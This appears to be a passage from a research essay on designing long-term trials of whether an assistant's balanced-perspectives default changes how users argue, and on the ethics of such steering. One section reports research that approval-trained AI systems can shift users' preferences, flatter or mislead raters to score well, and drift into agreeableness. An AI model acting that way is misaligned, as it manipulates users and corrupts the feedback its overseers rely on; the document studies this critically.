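| Reading | Sets out several views without taking a side |
| Practice | Asks the user to make the case against their own view, then sets out the same views |

Ines's assistant is the reading version, which gives people several views to read. If the reading group ends up arguing differently from the no-change group, people have learned something from reading several views. If only the practice group does, people have to produce the opposing case themselves to learn from it.

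The no-change assistant has to differ noticeably from the reading one. Anthropic already wants Claude to give balanced answers about politics, so a study using Claude might compare one balanced assistant with another. People also have to encounter the default often enough. Someone who used an assistant as often as Velez and colleagues' participants would have about 210 conversations in six months. If 5.75% of those touched on politics or social issues, only about 12 would bring a balanced reply, compared with Ines's 60. Assigning everyone one contested question a week would add 26.

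After six months, everyone goes back to the no-change version, so any later difference has to come from what people carried over. The researchers test them without any assistant one week, three months and six months later. Waiting a week makes it less likely that the first test picks up annoyance or tiredness, which could explain some of the losses in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

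Each test needs topics that participants haven't discussed with the assistant or seen in an earlier test. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a study that gave people different kinds of fact-checking help and tested them again a week later. In the US, all groups did better on claims they had already seen, by similar amounts. In Singapore, people who had used a chatbot did worse on the repeated claims. Some topics will be harder than others, so researchers should also randomise which topics each participant gets at each test.

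### What to measure

Questionnaires are the cheapest option. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, recommend a 13-item scale on which people rate statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). Disagreeing with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", for example, earns a higher score. People who score well tend to avoid many errors of reasoning, but they show as much myside bias as anyone else. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, because avoiding myside bias is central to being open-minded. One reason may be that the statements are so general that someone can sincerely agree that people should revise their opinions while thinking of where they shop rather than how they vote. Ines's score could therefore rise without any change in what she says at lunch.

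Humility questionnaires have a similar problem. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023) had 303 people rate statements such as "I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them". The participants then debated university tuition fees in small groups for 15 minutes, and linguists used recordings of the debates to score how humbly each person behaved. The four parts of the questionnaire had almost no correlation with the linguists' scores (between −0.07 and 0.05).

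Christakis and Grossmann (2026) describe a questionnaire that stays closer to behaviour. People recall three recent disagreements, including one in which they were wrong and one in which they were right, and answer yes-or-no questions about what they did. The questionnaire would suit Ines's lunch well, but it depends on her memory, and she may remember herself as fairer than she was.

Researchers can also count the arguments people produce. They might ask participants to write what they would say to a friend about a new topic, such as banning electric scooters, with instructions that don't mention the other side. Raters who don't know which group a participant was in then count the distinct, relevant arguments against the writer's view. Longer answers will contain more arguments of every kind, so the raters should report the counts for both sides. The count also can't show whether opponents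 would recognise the arguments as their own.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, devised a test of how well people can argue for a view they oppose. Participants imagined talking to an opponent on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit and gave three reasons the opponent might offer. Ten people who really held the opposing view rated each reason without knowing who had written it. A reason passed if the raters agreed with it at least as much as with reasons from their own side. Because participants were asked for the opposing case, the test doesn't measure whether they would think to make it unprompted. Brand and colleagues also found high levels of mutual understanding, which leaves less room for improvement. Before the rating, they removed the sarcastic and insulting remarks that many participants had included, though these would matter a good deal in a real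 conversation.

The two tasks work well together if the open-ended one comes first, because comparing the results separates ability from disposition.

To measure inquiry, researchers could give people 20 minutes to prepare an answer to a new question using an ordinary search engine with AI summaries switched off. Participants would first state their view, and software would record what they typed and opened. Researchers could then measure the share of searches that look for evidence against that view, and whether participants checked any claim in a second source. A search for "scooter ban injuries before and after" is more open than one for "why scooters are dangerous". But people search more carefully when they know someone is recording them, and researchers couldn't tell from the recording whether participants read the pages they opened.

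Automaticity scales could show whether asking what the other side would say has become a habit. In *Age differences in routine formation*, people rated how far taking a pill was something they did "automatically", "without thinking", "without having to consciously remember" and "before I realized I was doing it". Ines would rate the same phrases for asking herself what an opponent would say. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, Gardner and Tang (2013) had 20 students think aloud as they completed habit questionnaires about behaviours such as snacking. Problems came up in 10% of answers, and some students weren't confident that they could judge how automatic a behaviour was. A passing thought is probably harder to notice than a snack. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* also mentions a criticism that such ratings may only reflect how often people do something.

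The test closest to Ines's lunch would be a conversation with a stranger who disagrees with her. Afterwards, the stranger could rate from 1 to 7 how far he accepts her description of his view. The main weakness is that he may mistake good manners for open-mindedness. Hanel and colleagues' linguists tried to avoid this by scoring how much people interrupted, how they responded to others and how certain they sounded. Friends could also rate her, as in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*. They have seen her argue when nobody was studying her, but their ratings will partly depend on whether they agree with her.

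With this many measures, one is likely to show a difference by chance, so the researchers should name a main measure in advance. Unprompted opposing arguments would be a good choice, because they are closest to the habit in question and cost much less to measure than staged conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends also specifying beforehand what would count as a change for the worse. Here, it could be that people list more views but become less able to say which the evidence supports.

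### Why text written with an assistant doesn't count

Scoring what people write while using the assistant would be much easier, because their messages already exist and researchers could use a language model to detect signs of humility in them. Mitchell and colleagues discuss such methods and caution that the resulting scores are only weak approximations that depend on context.

A more basic problem is that Ines's letter to the council may be balanced because the assistant's reply was, in which case scoring it would measure the treatment rather than its effect on her. Subtracting every argument that appeared in the reply would not solve this, because she might have thought of some of them herself. It would also penalise the reading group, whose assistant mentions more arguments. Her questions raise the same problem, since she may ask about repairs only because the assistant has just mentioned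 them.

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) argues that any claim about a change in people's own ability needs periodic tests that isolate that ability, such as short tasks without AI. Researchers can still use the messages to check how many balanced replies each person received and whether those in the practice group wrote the opposing case.

### How many people

Suppose two groups truly differ by d standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

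n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. An effect of 0.10 SD takes about 1,570 people per group, and one of 0.034 SD, the size of Velez and colleagues' main result, takes about 13,600.

Testing participants before the study reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the spread in final scores comes from differences that were there at the start. If the first and final scores have a correlation of r, researchers who adjust for the first score need only (1 − r²) times as many people.

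| True effect (SD) | No baseline test | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7, allowing for 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 | 300 | 1,140 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 6,900 | 2,600 | 9,900 |

Velez and colleagues' results imply an r of about 0.9. They compared 1,154 people with 1,412. Without earlier measurements, the standard error (how much an estimate varies by chance) would have been about √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) = 0.040, but they report 0.018. (0.018 ÷ 0.040)² is about 0.2, which is 1 − r² when r is about 0.9.

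That correlation is for opinions on one policy, which the researchers had measured several times before the treatment. Habits of argument will be harder to predict. Scores on the humility questionnaire that Hanel and colleagues used correlate at about 0.70 with the same people's scores three months later. The number of opposing arguments someone offers probably varies more, because it depends on the topic. If the counts for any two topics correlated at only 0.3, averaging over four topics at each test would raise the correlation between tests to about 0.63.

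If 30% of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit 43% more people to make up for it. If 30% instead stay in the study but stop using the assistant, and the default has no effect on them, an average effect of 0.10 SD shrinks to 0.07 SD and the study needs about twice as many people. Many participants are likely to stop using the assistant. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports that 99% of participants used a mental health chatbot in the first two weeks, but only 42% used it at all between weeks 11 and 26. The planned programme had ended after six weeks, so continued payments or reminders might keep more people involved.

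Three groups of 1,140 make about 3,400 people. Paying each of them $4 a week for six months would cost about $350,000, not including the tests. Velez and colleagues paid that rate to participants who had at least ten conversations. Recruitment is also difficult. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled.

### How quickly effects fade

The sample also has to be large enough for whatever effect remains at the last test. In Velez and colleagues' test of one-sided and balanced answers about social media, the difference in opinion fell from 0.168 to 0.101 SD in three weeks. If an effect loses the same proportion every week, its half-life is

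h = 3 × ln 2 ÷ ln(0.168 ÷ 0.101) ≈ 4.1 weeks

This half-life estimate comes from two noisy points, with standard errors of 0.037 and 0.040. If the first figure was one standard error too low and the second was one standard error too high, the half-life is under two weeks. If the errors went the other way, the effect didn't fade at all. The later surveys still fit the curve fairly well. It predicts an effect of 0.04 SD after nine weeks, and the researchers measured 0.03.

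With a four-week half-life, about 11% of an effect remains after three months and 1% after six. Mahjabin and Baten's lesson in humility produced an effect of about 0.25 SD. If a default had an effect of the same size and it faded at this rate, 0.03 SD would remain at the three-month test, too little to detect with 1,140 people per group. For 0.10 SD to remain at six months, the half-life would have to be about 20 weeks.

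Part of an effect may fade quickly while a small remainder lasts. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel 0.46 SD warmer towards Republicans, and about 0.15 SD of this remained a week later, which implies a half-life of four or five days. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first and by 1.9 points after a typical gap of ten months. Even with a four-week half-life, almost nothing would have been left by then. A third test is useful because two cannot distinguish this pattern from decay at a constant rate.

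The researchers should also commit to the later tests whatever the first one shows, because some differences appear late. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt no more competent than the others at the end of the break, but felt more competent two weeks later. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after their final one, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

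### What could spoil the comparison

Uneven dropout is the most serious risk, because the practice version takes more effort to use. Suppose it has no effect, and half of each group are careful thinkers who offer two opposing arguments while the rest offer one, so every group averages 1.5. If 40% of the less careful half leave the practice group because they dislike the extra work, its average rises to about 1.63 although nobody has changed. In Velez and colleagues' trial, 81% of every group answered the final survey, but all their participants had a similar experience with the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues used a method that assumes dropouts resemble participants with similar recorded answers, which may not be true of people who leave out of impatience. A stricter check is to recalculate the result under the least favourable assumptions about who left. Researchers should also keep testing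 people who have stopped using the assistant.

People may also use other assistants. If the no-change group gets balanced answers from them, the groups will look too similar. Velez and colleagues made it easier to switch to their platform by letting people bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. That summary could include a request for straight answers, which would override the default. Researchers should probably respect the request and count its influence as part of the intent-to-treat effect.

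Ibrahim and colleagues used one fixed version of GPT-4o for their three-week trial, but over six months people might leave a fixed assistant for newer models. Updating all three versions of the assistant on the same day would keep the comparison fair. The researchers would then need to ask each version the same questions every week, because an update might make the no-change assistant more balanced.

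Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) cites evidence that revealing an experiment's purpose usually changes the results little, but six months of balanced replies are a strong hint about how to answer a questionnaire on open-mindedness. Questionnaires can also understate improvement, because people's standards may change. Ines might notice how often she ignores the other side and give herself a lower score than before, although she has improved. Brand and colleagues list this problem, known as response shift, among the weaknesses of questionnaires. Having a different research team run the tests without mentioning the assistant would reduce the first problem. Scoring what people do, instead of asking them to rate themselves, would reduce both.

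### Who could run it

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, called on language model developers to measure how users change over time instead of only evaluating replies. They want measures of changes in users' behaviour, collections of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that use both to reduce long-term harm. Comparing ways to gather the evidence, they note that participants in randomised trials know they are being watched, and that most records of ordinary use belong to companies. Simulating users puts nobody at risk, but it cannot reveal an effect missing from the data behind the simulation.

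*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that evidence from long studies generally arrives after developers have finished the model. Results from the study described here would arrive after a year, when the assistant it tested might be obsolete. They would still be useful if later models shared the style of reply being studied. The study could also show whether a quick test predicts the six-month result. If it does, developers could use that test on new models.

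Developers are in the best position to run such a study. They often release a change gradually, and if they choose at random who gets it first, the people still waiting form a control group. Even 13,600 people per group would be a small fraction of a popular assistant's users. But an ordinary gradual rollout lasts weeks, and no control group remains once everyone has the new default. To measure durability, a company would have to give the default to one random group for six months and then withdraw it, while keeping it from another random group for the whole year.

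A company's records also don't cover what people do away from its assistant, such as at Ines's lunch. To measure that, the company would need to invite a random sample of both groups to take the tests, preferably with outside researchers who had published their plan in advance and were free to report a result the company disliked. Academics can work without a company, as Velez and colleagues did by building their own platform, but then they have to persuade people to switch from the assistant they know.

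Academic researchers ask for consent at the start of a trial, but users in a rollout may not know that they are in an experiment. Velez and colleagues told participants how long the study would last and that they might encounter persuasive information, but not what the hidden instructions said. Researchers studying defaults could similarly tell participants that the assistant's way of answering may vary for six months, then explain the rest afterwards. They should ask separately for permission to read conversations, because people tell an assistant things they would not expect a researcher to see. Friends who rate a participant and strangers who are recorded arguing with her would also have to consent.

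## Arguments over when shaping how people think is legitimate

An experiment could show that a default changes how people argue, but not whether a developer may legitimately choose the default for that purpose. Steering means choosing an assistant's behaviour in order to change what users believe, value or habitually do. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have argued for two decades about similar choices by governments and employers, usually ones meant to influence what people eat or how much they save. Ines's case adds a difficulty, because a default that changed how she weighs arguments could also change how she judges the default.

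### Some default is unavoidable

Suppose the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, list four ways she could arrange the food. She could try to make customers better off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Thaler, an economist, doubt that anyone would defend the second or third. The fourth is difficult because, if the order affects what people choose, they may have no settled preference for her to follow. Since she has to influence them somehow, she may as well try to make them better off.

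A developer has to choose how an assistant responds when a user asks about something like rent control. The assistant can give one view, several views, a question or a refusal, and any of these could affect the user. So influence alone is not a reason to object to a default. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, says the same of nudges in general, but accepts that people can reasonably object to particular ones.

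The argument that shaping is unavoidable doesn't justify every aim. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, compare it to excusing a killing because everyone must die someday. Someone who chooses an arrangement in order to affect people has to answer for that aim, even if the same arrangement could have affected them by accident. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes at length from an essay by the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who agree that unavoidable shaping must be permissible but still think that calculated shaping imposes one person's will on another.

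The developer's aim affects what it does next, even if Ines reads the same three perspectives today whatever that aim is. A developer that wants to inform her will add a good fourth perspective when it learns of one. A developer that wants to make her politics more moderate will first check whether the fourth perspective does that, and may leave it out.

An essay in Cato Unbound, an online journal, warns that a series of small steps can shift what people regard as the reasonable middle. Banning smoking on aeroplanes once seemed like a compromise, and later so did banning it in bars. An AI developer could similarly extend an assistant's balanced answers from elections to family quarrels, in steps too small to provoke an argument.

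### Easy exit and people's own judgement

Sunstein and Thaler set two conditions for a legitimate nudge. People must be able to avoid it easily, and it should leave them better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) divides the cases into three kinds.

In the simplest cases, people already have a goal and the nudge helps them reach it, as a satnav does. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and he is glad when his doctor texts him. In other cases, people know they lack self-control. Ted wants to stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet get him to quit. In the hardest cases, the nudge creates the preference. Mary's default is a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't switch, but she would also have liked an expensive plan with better cover if that had been her default.

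A multi-perspective default could belong to any of these. If Ines wants to understand the dispute over rent control, the default is like Luke's text messages. If she knows that she skips articles she disagrees with and wishes she didn't, it is more like Ted's cigarette packets. If she has never considered how she wants an assistant to present a dispute, she is like Mary.

Critics doubt that being able to opt out easily protects people much. Hansen and Jespersen point out that policy-makers use nudges precisely where people tend not to act on their considered preferences, so the freedom to choose otherwise may exist only in principle. The Afghan savings experiment supports this, since few employees changed their contribution rate even after a text message explained how. Sunstein replies in *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018) that nudges always preserve freedom of choice, that most are transparent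 and that many are educational.

De Marco and Douglas, however, argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. Ines can ask for a straight answer at any time, but she doesn't know why the assistant doesn't normally give her one, and knowing might make her want to ask.

### Influence that bypasses reasoning

Hausman and Welch argue that a person can keep every option and still lose autonomy, by which they mean control over her own evaluations and deliberation. They compare a law requiring seat belts with an imaginary scheme that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. Only the law is coercive, but they find the message more threatening because the driver knows what the law demands and decides to comply, while the viewer makes no such decision.

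Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, adds that many nudges work best when people don't know about them. He distinguishes between announcing that a government will use a kind of influence and enabling people to spot each instance of it. He requires the second, so that anyone watchful enough can object. Velez and colleagues' participants had only the first, weaker protection, because they couldn't tell which remarks the hidden instructions had produced.

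Users can notice the format of a default without knowing how the assistant selects what to say. Ines can see that each reply contains three perspectives, but she can't see a fourth that the assistant left out, or tell whether it describes the landlords more sympathetically to her than to other users.

Unlike a message flashed on a screen, the replies do consist of arguments. Hausman and Welch are also more comfortable with measures that counteract poor judgement without pushing people towards a particular option, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase. A multi-perspective default looks like such a measure. But it could still influence Ines without engaging her reasoning, for instance if three paragraphs of equal length make her think the evidence for each view is equally strong.

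Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between giving reasons and bypassing them. One view, described in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that only slow, conscious reflection responds to genuine reasons, and that nudges work on faster and less rational processes. But the philosopher Neil Levy argues that some nudges give reasons. On this view, Ines isn't being irrational if she takes the assistant's style as advice from a source she trusts.

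The developer might still be taking advantage of the user. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that nudging can be compatible with good reasoning, but worries that designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. Advice deserves trust only if the adviser would give it for the reasons it appears to be based on.

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out open manipulation, such as sulking or making someone feel guilty, and includes acceptable influence, such as a teacher quietly putting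 the easy examples first.

Knowing whether the influence depends on staying hidden may help in judging whether it is legitimate. A developer could test this by telling a random half of its users what the default is for. If the effect persisted among them, they could presumably see the purpose and accept it. If it disappeared, it might have relied on their ignorance, or they might dislike being steered, even by good arguments.

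### Building competence and withholding information

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think boosts respect people's agency better than nudges do, because a person has to cooperate to learn a skill and can then decide when to use it. By this reasoning, an assistant that offers to help Ines practise making the landlords' case is easier to justify than one that makes the case for her and relies on her to absorb the method.

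But someone still has to decide which skills are worth building, and a boost that worked well enough could become a habit. If Ines came to ask automatically what the other side would say, she would no longer be choosing to do it each time. Defenders of boosts can answer that she chose to start and can still override the habit.

Alvin Goldman defends a different kind of intervention, which he calls epistemic paternalism. It means controlling the information people receive, without asking them, so that they form more accurate beliefs. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury, because jurors might give them too much weight. A multi-perspective default also withholds information, in this case the assistant's own verdict, which a developer might fear users would adopt without looking at the evidence.

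Jurors, though, are deciding someone else's fate, under published rules and with lawyers on both sides who can challenge what the judge excludes. Ines is making up her own mind, and nobody argues on her behalf for including the assistant's assessment. A developer can answer part of this objection by having the assistant give its assessment when she asks for it. The default then only delays the assessment, which is much easier to defend than refusing to give it.

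### When the default changes the person judging it

All of these positions allow us to ask people whether they are glad of the influence. Suppose Ines rates two styles of reply out of 10, first before she has used either for long, and again after six months of using one. The numbers are invented.

| When she rates them | Several perspectives | A straight answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 6 |
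| After six months of several perspectives | 8 | 3 |
| After six months of straight answers | 3 | 8 |

If the developer surveyed her in the seventh month, she would approve of whichever default it had chosen. Her approval would be sincere in either case, but the developer could not use it to tell which default was better for her.

Sunstein recognises the problem in Mary's case and quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. He still thinks people's later judgement is useful because it rules out some nudges. If Ines hated balanced replies after six months, her reaction would count against those replies. When people would be happy either way, he turns to their welfare or to what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) also conclude that the standard gives no single answer for experiences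 that transform people, and suggest that welfare might settle it.

One could also ask what Ines would prefer if she were fully informed and unbiased. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this assumes people have stable preferences underneath their mistakes, which behavioural economists have not found.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks for a test of legitimate nudging that considers a person's values both before and after the nudge. For example, a government might nudge a man to adopt a child when he values a child-free life slightly more than life as a parent. Once he becomes a parent, he will love the child and be glad of the nudge. If his later approval were enough to justify the nudge, the government could defend changing his values by pointing to approval that the change itself produced.

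Asking people what they prefer both before and after a nudge is better than asking only afterwards, but Pettigrew shows that it isn't enough. Suppose someone values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After he becomes a parent, his life disappoints him so much that he values it at only 12, but he values a child-free life even less, at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet it seems wrong to nudge him towards it.

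Pettigrew therefore has people combine the values they hold at different times, giving each a weight. If the present counts three times as much as the future, becoming a parent scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

while remaining child-free scores 120, because in that life his values never change. The nudge is illegitimate. In general, a nudge is legitimate only if it comes out ahead on these combined values both before and after it takes place.

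With the same weights, six months of balanced replies would score ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 8 = 5.75 for Ines at the start, and six months of straight answers ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 8 = 6.5. She would end up equally pleased with either, so her initial preference for straight answers decides the result, and the balanced default fails.

The test is easier to pass when the later approval is strong. In Pettigrew's first example, a man values parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but once he is a parent he values parenthood at 128. He would endorse the nudge in advance if he gave his future values a weight of just over 1/30, because at exactly 1/30 the two options are equal (8 + 120/30 = 12). By the same arithmetic, an assistant that made its users fervent about their new values would pass more easily than one that left them mildly content.

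Pettigrew's account offers some protection against this, because it lets people give little weight to a future self they don't recognise, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. But Ines has probably never assigned weights to her future selves. Pettigrew would then allow the nudge only if there were strong evidence that the weights she would choose favour it. Otherwise, a powerful institution would be deciding what its citizens want, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He is writing about governments but suggests that the objection may apply to any actor with great power over people's lives. That could include the developer of an assistant that millions consult.

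A default of presenting several perspectives also rests on a view about how to reason well, and Ines might reject that view. She may think it sensible to find a trustworthy expert and accept the expert's answer. Pettigrew argues that when two people know the arguments and still disagree about what is rational, the one nudging the other should nearly always defer. He makes an exception for people who hold their view because of misleading evidence. If Ines trusts an expert only because she has never heard that others disagree, the assistant can tell her that they do.

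### Systems trained on people's approval

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI system can change people's preferences without its developer intending it, because doing so raises the system's score. In the paper's example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he dislikes them and scores the experience at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores it at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, which option scores better depends on whether the developer uses Bob's original preferences or his new ones.

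| Standards used to score every period | Two periods | Three periods |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −200 | −300 |
| Bob's at the time | −100 + 100 = 0 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +200 | +300 |

For a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, converting him is worthwhile over three periods but not over two. If only his final opinion counts, it is worthwhile from the first period.

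Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training assistants resembles the last row. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies after reading them, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A reply can therefore score well by flattering or misleading the person who rates it.

Using Bob's original standards throughout avoids his conversion but can hold people back. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted in the first week might keep encouraging unhealthy thought patterns that the patient would otherwise have come to question. An assistant that always respected Ines's initial preference for straight answers could also stop her from discovering that she likes hearing several views.

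Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious one allows a system to influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. Under this objective, the system would leave Bob alone.

It is unclear what doing nothing would mean in Ines's case, because the assistant has to answer in some style. If straight answers are the baseline, the balanced default fails because she prefers straight answers at the start. But after six months of balanced replies she would object to straight answers, so they fail if balanced replies are the baseline. The rule therefore favours whichever default is already in place and can't help a developer choose the first one.

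The numbers also aren't enough to tell a good influence from a bad one. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical structure can seem sinister or benign depending on the story. A teenager who hates practising the violin and later loves it would have the same pattern of scores as Bob.

### Teaching and indoctrination

Teachers change their students' standards on purpose. A student who finishes a statistics course may reject arguments that used to convince her, and few people think she has been wronged. Philosophers of education have tried to distinguish this from indoctrination by the content of the lessons, the teaching methods, the teacher's intentions and the state of mind students end up in.

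One influential account defines indoctrination by its result, which is that people hold their beliefs in a way that evidence and argument can no longer change. It focuses on the result because content, methods and intentions are less reliable tests. A teacher can drill students in true beliefs they can't defend, and a sincere teacher with good intentions can still leave a class dogmatic. Methods are a poor guide with young children, who have to learn some things by repetition before they can follow the reasons. Harvey Siegel, who defends critical thinking as an aim of education, allows teachers to instil some beliefs before children can grasp the reasons, provided they later help the children examine them.

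This suggests that asking Ines when it would be a mistake to present both sides is better than asking whether she likes balanced replies. If she answers that it would be wrong to treat a link between vaccines and autism as an open question, she can assess the method and set it aside. If every one-sided statement now strikes her as unfair, she has picked up a rule she can't examine. A habit of looking for objections has an advantage here over a habit of expecting agreement, because she can use it to look for objections to the habit itself, though she might never do so.

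Bovens asks when a nudge genuinely changes someone's preferences. He compares people who respond to a nudge with the fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. If the fox wants them again once the vine is lower, his preference never really changed. A genuine change has to fit with the person's other preferences and last without the nudge. Researchers would test something close to this second condition by taking the default away.

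Bovens sees a tension between the temporary and lasting effects of nudges. A change that disappears when the nudge is removed leaves people acting in ways that don't fit with the rest of what they want. A change that lasts and spreads avoids this problem, but means someone else has altered more of the person. He also warns that constant nudging may make people less able to take responsibility for themselves, though he considers this an empirical question.

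Schools have safeguards that assistants mostly lack. Students know they are in a lesson, outsiders can read the syllabus, and over the years most students have many teachers who disagree with one another. The undergraduates in Bishop and colleagues' critical thinking class had enrolled in a course with an openly stated purpose, whereas Ines only wanted to know about rent control.

### Four cases

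These arguments suggest six questions about a default: whether users know about it and its purpose, whether they can easily opt out, whether it engages their reasoning, whose interest it serves, whether its effects are reversible, and how many people it reaches. The table applies these questions to four imaginary cases. In the first, a developer openly adopts a multi-perspective default to help people understand disputes. In the second, it adopts the same default but secretly aims to make users' politics more moderate. In the third, it trains an assistant on users' ratings, and the assistant becomes agreeable because people rate agreement highly. In the fourth, a school gives students an assistant that questions them before it helps, and they can't switch the questioning off.

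| Test | Open balance | Secret moderation | Trained agreement | Compulsory questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Easy exit | Yes | Yes, but users don't know why they might want it | Only for users who notice | No |
| Engages reasons | Partly | Partly | Very little | Yes, if students take part |
| Whose interest | Mainly users' | The developer's idea of a better society | Users' immediate pleasure and the developer's sales | Students' |
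| Reversible | The setting is; a habit may not be | The same | The same | The rule ends with the course; a skill may last |
| Scale | Possibly millions | Possibly millions | Possibly millions | One school |

Under most of the positions described here, the first two defaults differ even if they produce identical replies. Anyone who cares only about effects on users may see no difference. But users can't object to the aim of the secret version if they don't know about it, and the developer has a motive to adjust the replies whenever balance fails to moderate people. Bovens is also more troubled by nudges that serve society at a person's expense, or that promote something she doesn't consider good for her. Some users might welcome moderation if the developer asked them, but then the developer wouldn't need to keep it secret.

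Agreement does best on user approval, a test that the table leaves out. Users may approve of it beforehand, at the time and afterwards, since many people prefer an assistant that agrees with them. It is also the hardest case for anyone who defines steering by intention, because the developer may only have wanted good ratings. But once the developer knows what its training has produced, keeping the agreeable assistant is a choice, so Hansen and Jespersen's point about responsibility still applies. Approval conflicts here with the test of whether the assistant engages people's reasons, and it is the weaker evidence, because people who rarely hear objections have less chance to discover what they are missing.

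The compulsory assistant engages students' reasons better than the other three, but students can't opt out of it. Hausman and Welch's comparison with seat belts favours it over secret moderation, because students know exactly what the school requires and can complain. The Turkish maths experiment also suggests that limiting an assistant can protect students' learning. But the justification depends on the school's recognised responsibility for what its students learn. A company that forced every adult user to answer questions before getting help could not appeal to that responsibility. Even a school should probably make exceptions, for example for a student who is still learning the language and needs help with wording rather than reasoning.

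Requiring that changes in how people think be reversible conflicts with the purpose of teaching, because a student who could forget her reasoning skills as soon as the course ended would have gained nothing from it. A more sensible requirement is that users can reverse the arrangement and can choose not to use anything they keep from it. Skill at finding objections meets that condition better than a feeling that one-sided people are rude.

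If millions of people get the same three perspectives on rent control, a fourth may drop out of public debate. A developer could vary the perspectives from user to user, but then Ines couldn't tell whether the assistant had chosen hers to influence her, and outsiders would find it harder to check. Publishing how the assistant selects perspectives would help with both problems, though few users would read the explanation.

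Disclosure and easy exit weaken the default least in the first case, because a default that works through reasons should lose little of its effect when people know its purpose. The developer could explain the available styles to new users and let them choose before any default shapes their standards. It could then let them try another style for a few weeks and ask again. If Ines chose several perspectives both times, that would be better evidence that she approves of that style than a high rating in her seventh month of reading nothing else.

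## Limits set by developers and by law

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their assistants should behave, so outsiders can check whether each company discloses its aims and lets users opt out. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it published on 21 January 2026. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and it announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

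Both documents describe how the developers intend their models to behave. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always behave as they intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### What the companies say they want

Askell and colleagues want Claude to lean towards balanced information on political topics and avoid volunteering its opinions. It should try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This condition helps prevent false balance, since Claude can still state settled facts plainly. They also rule out "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy.

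They give two reasons for this. First, people across the political spectrum should be able to see Claude as fair, as they would expect of a professional who deals with the public. Second, Askell and colleagues want Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on it, and hope that AI will help people "be smarter and saner". When Anthropic chooses a default for the second reason, it is steering how users think, but it does so openly.

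Askell and colleagues worry that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to favour approaches that help people reason well without making everyone's views alike, though a way of reasoning can also spread as widely as an opinion.

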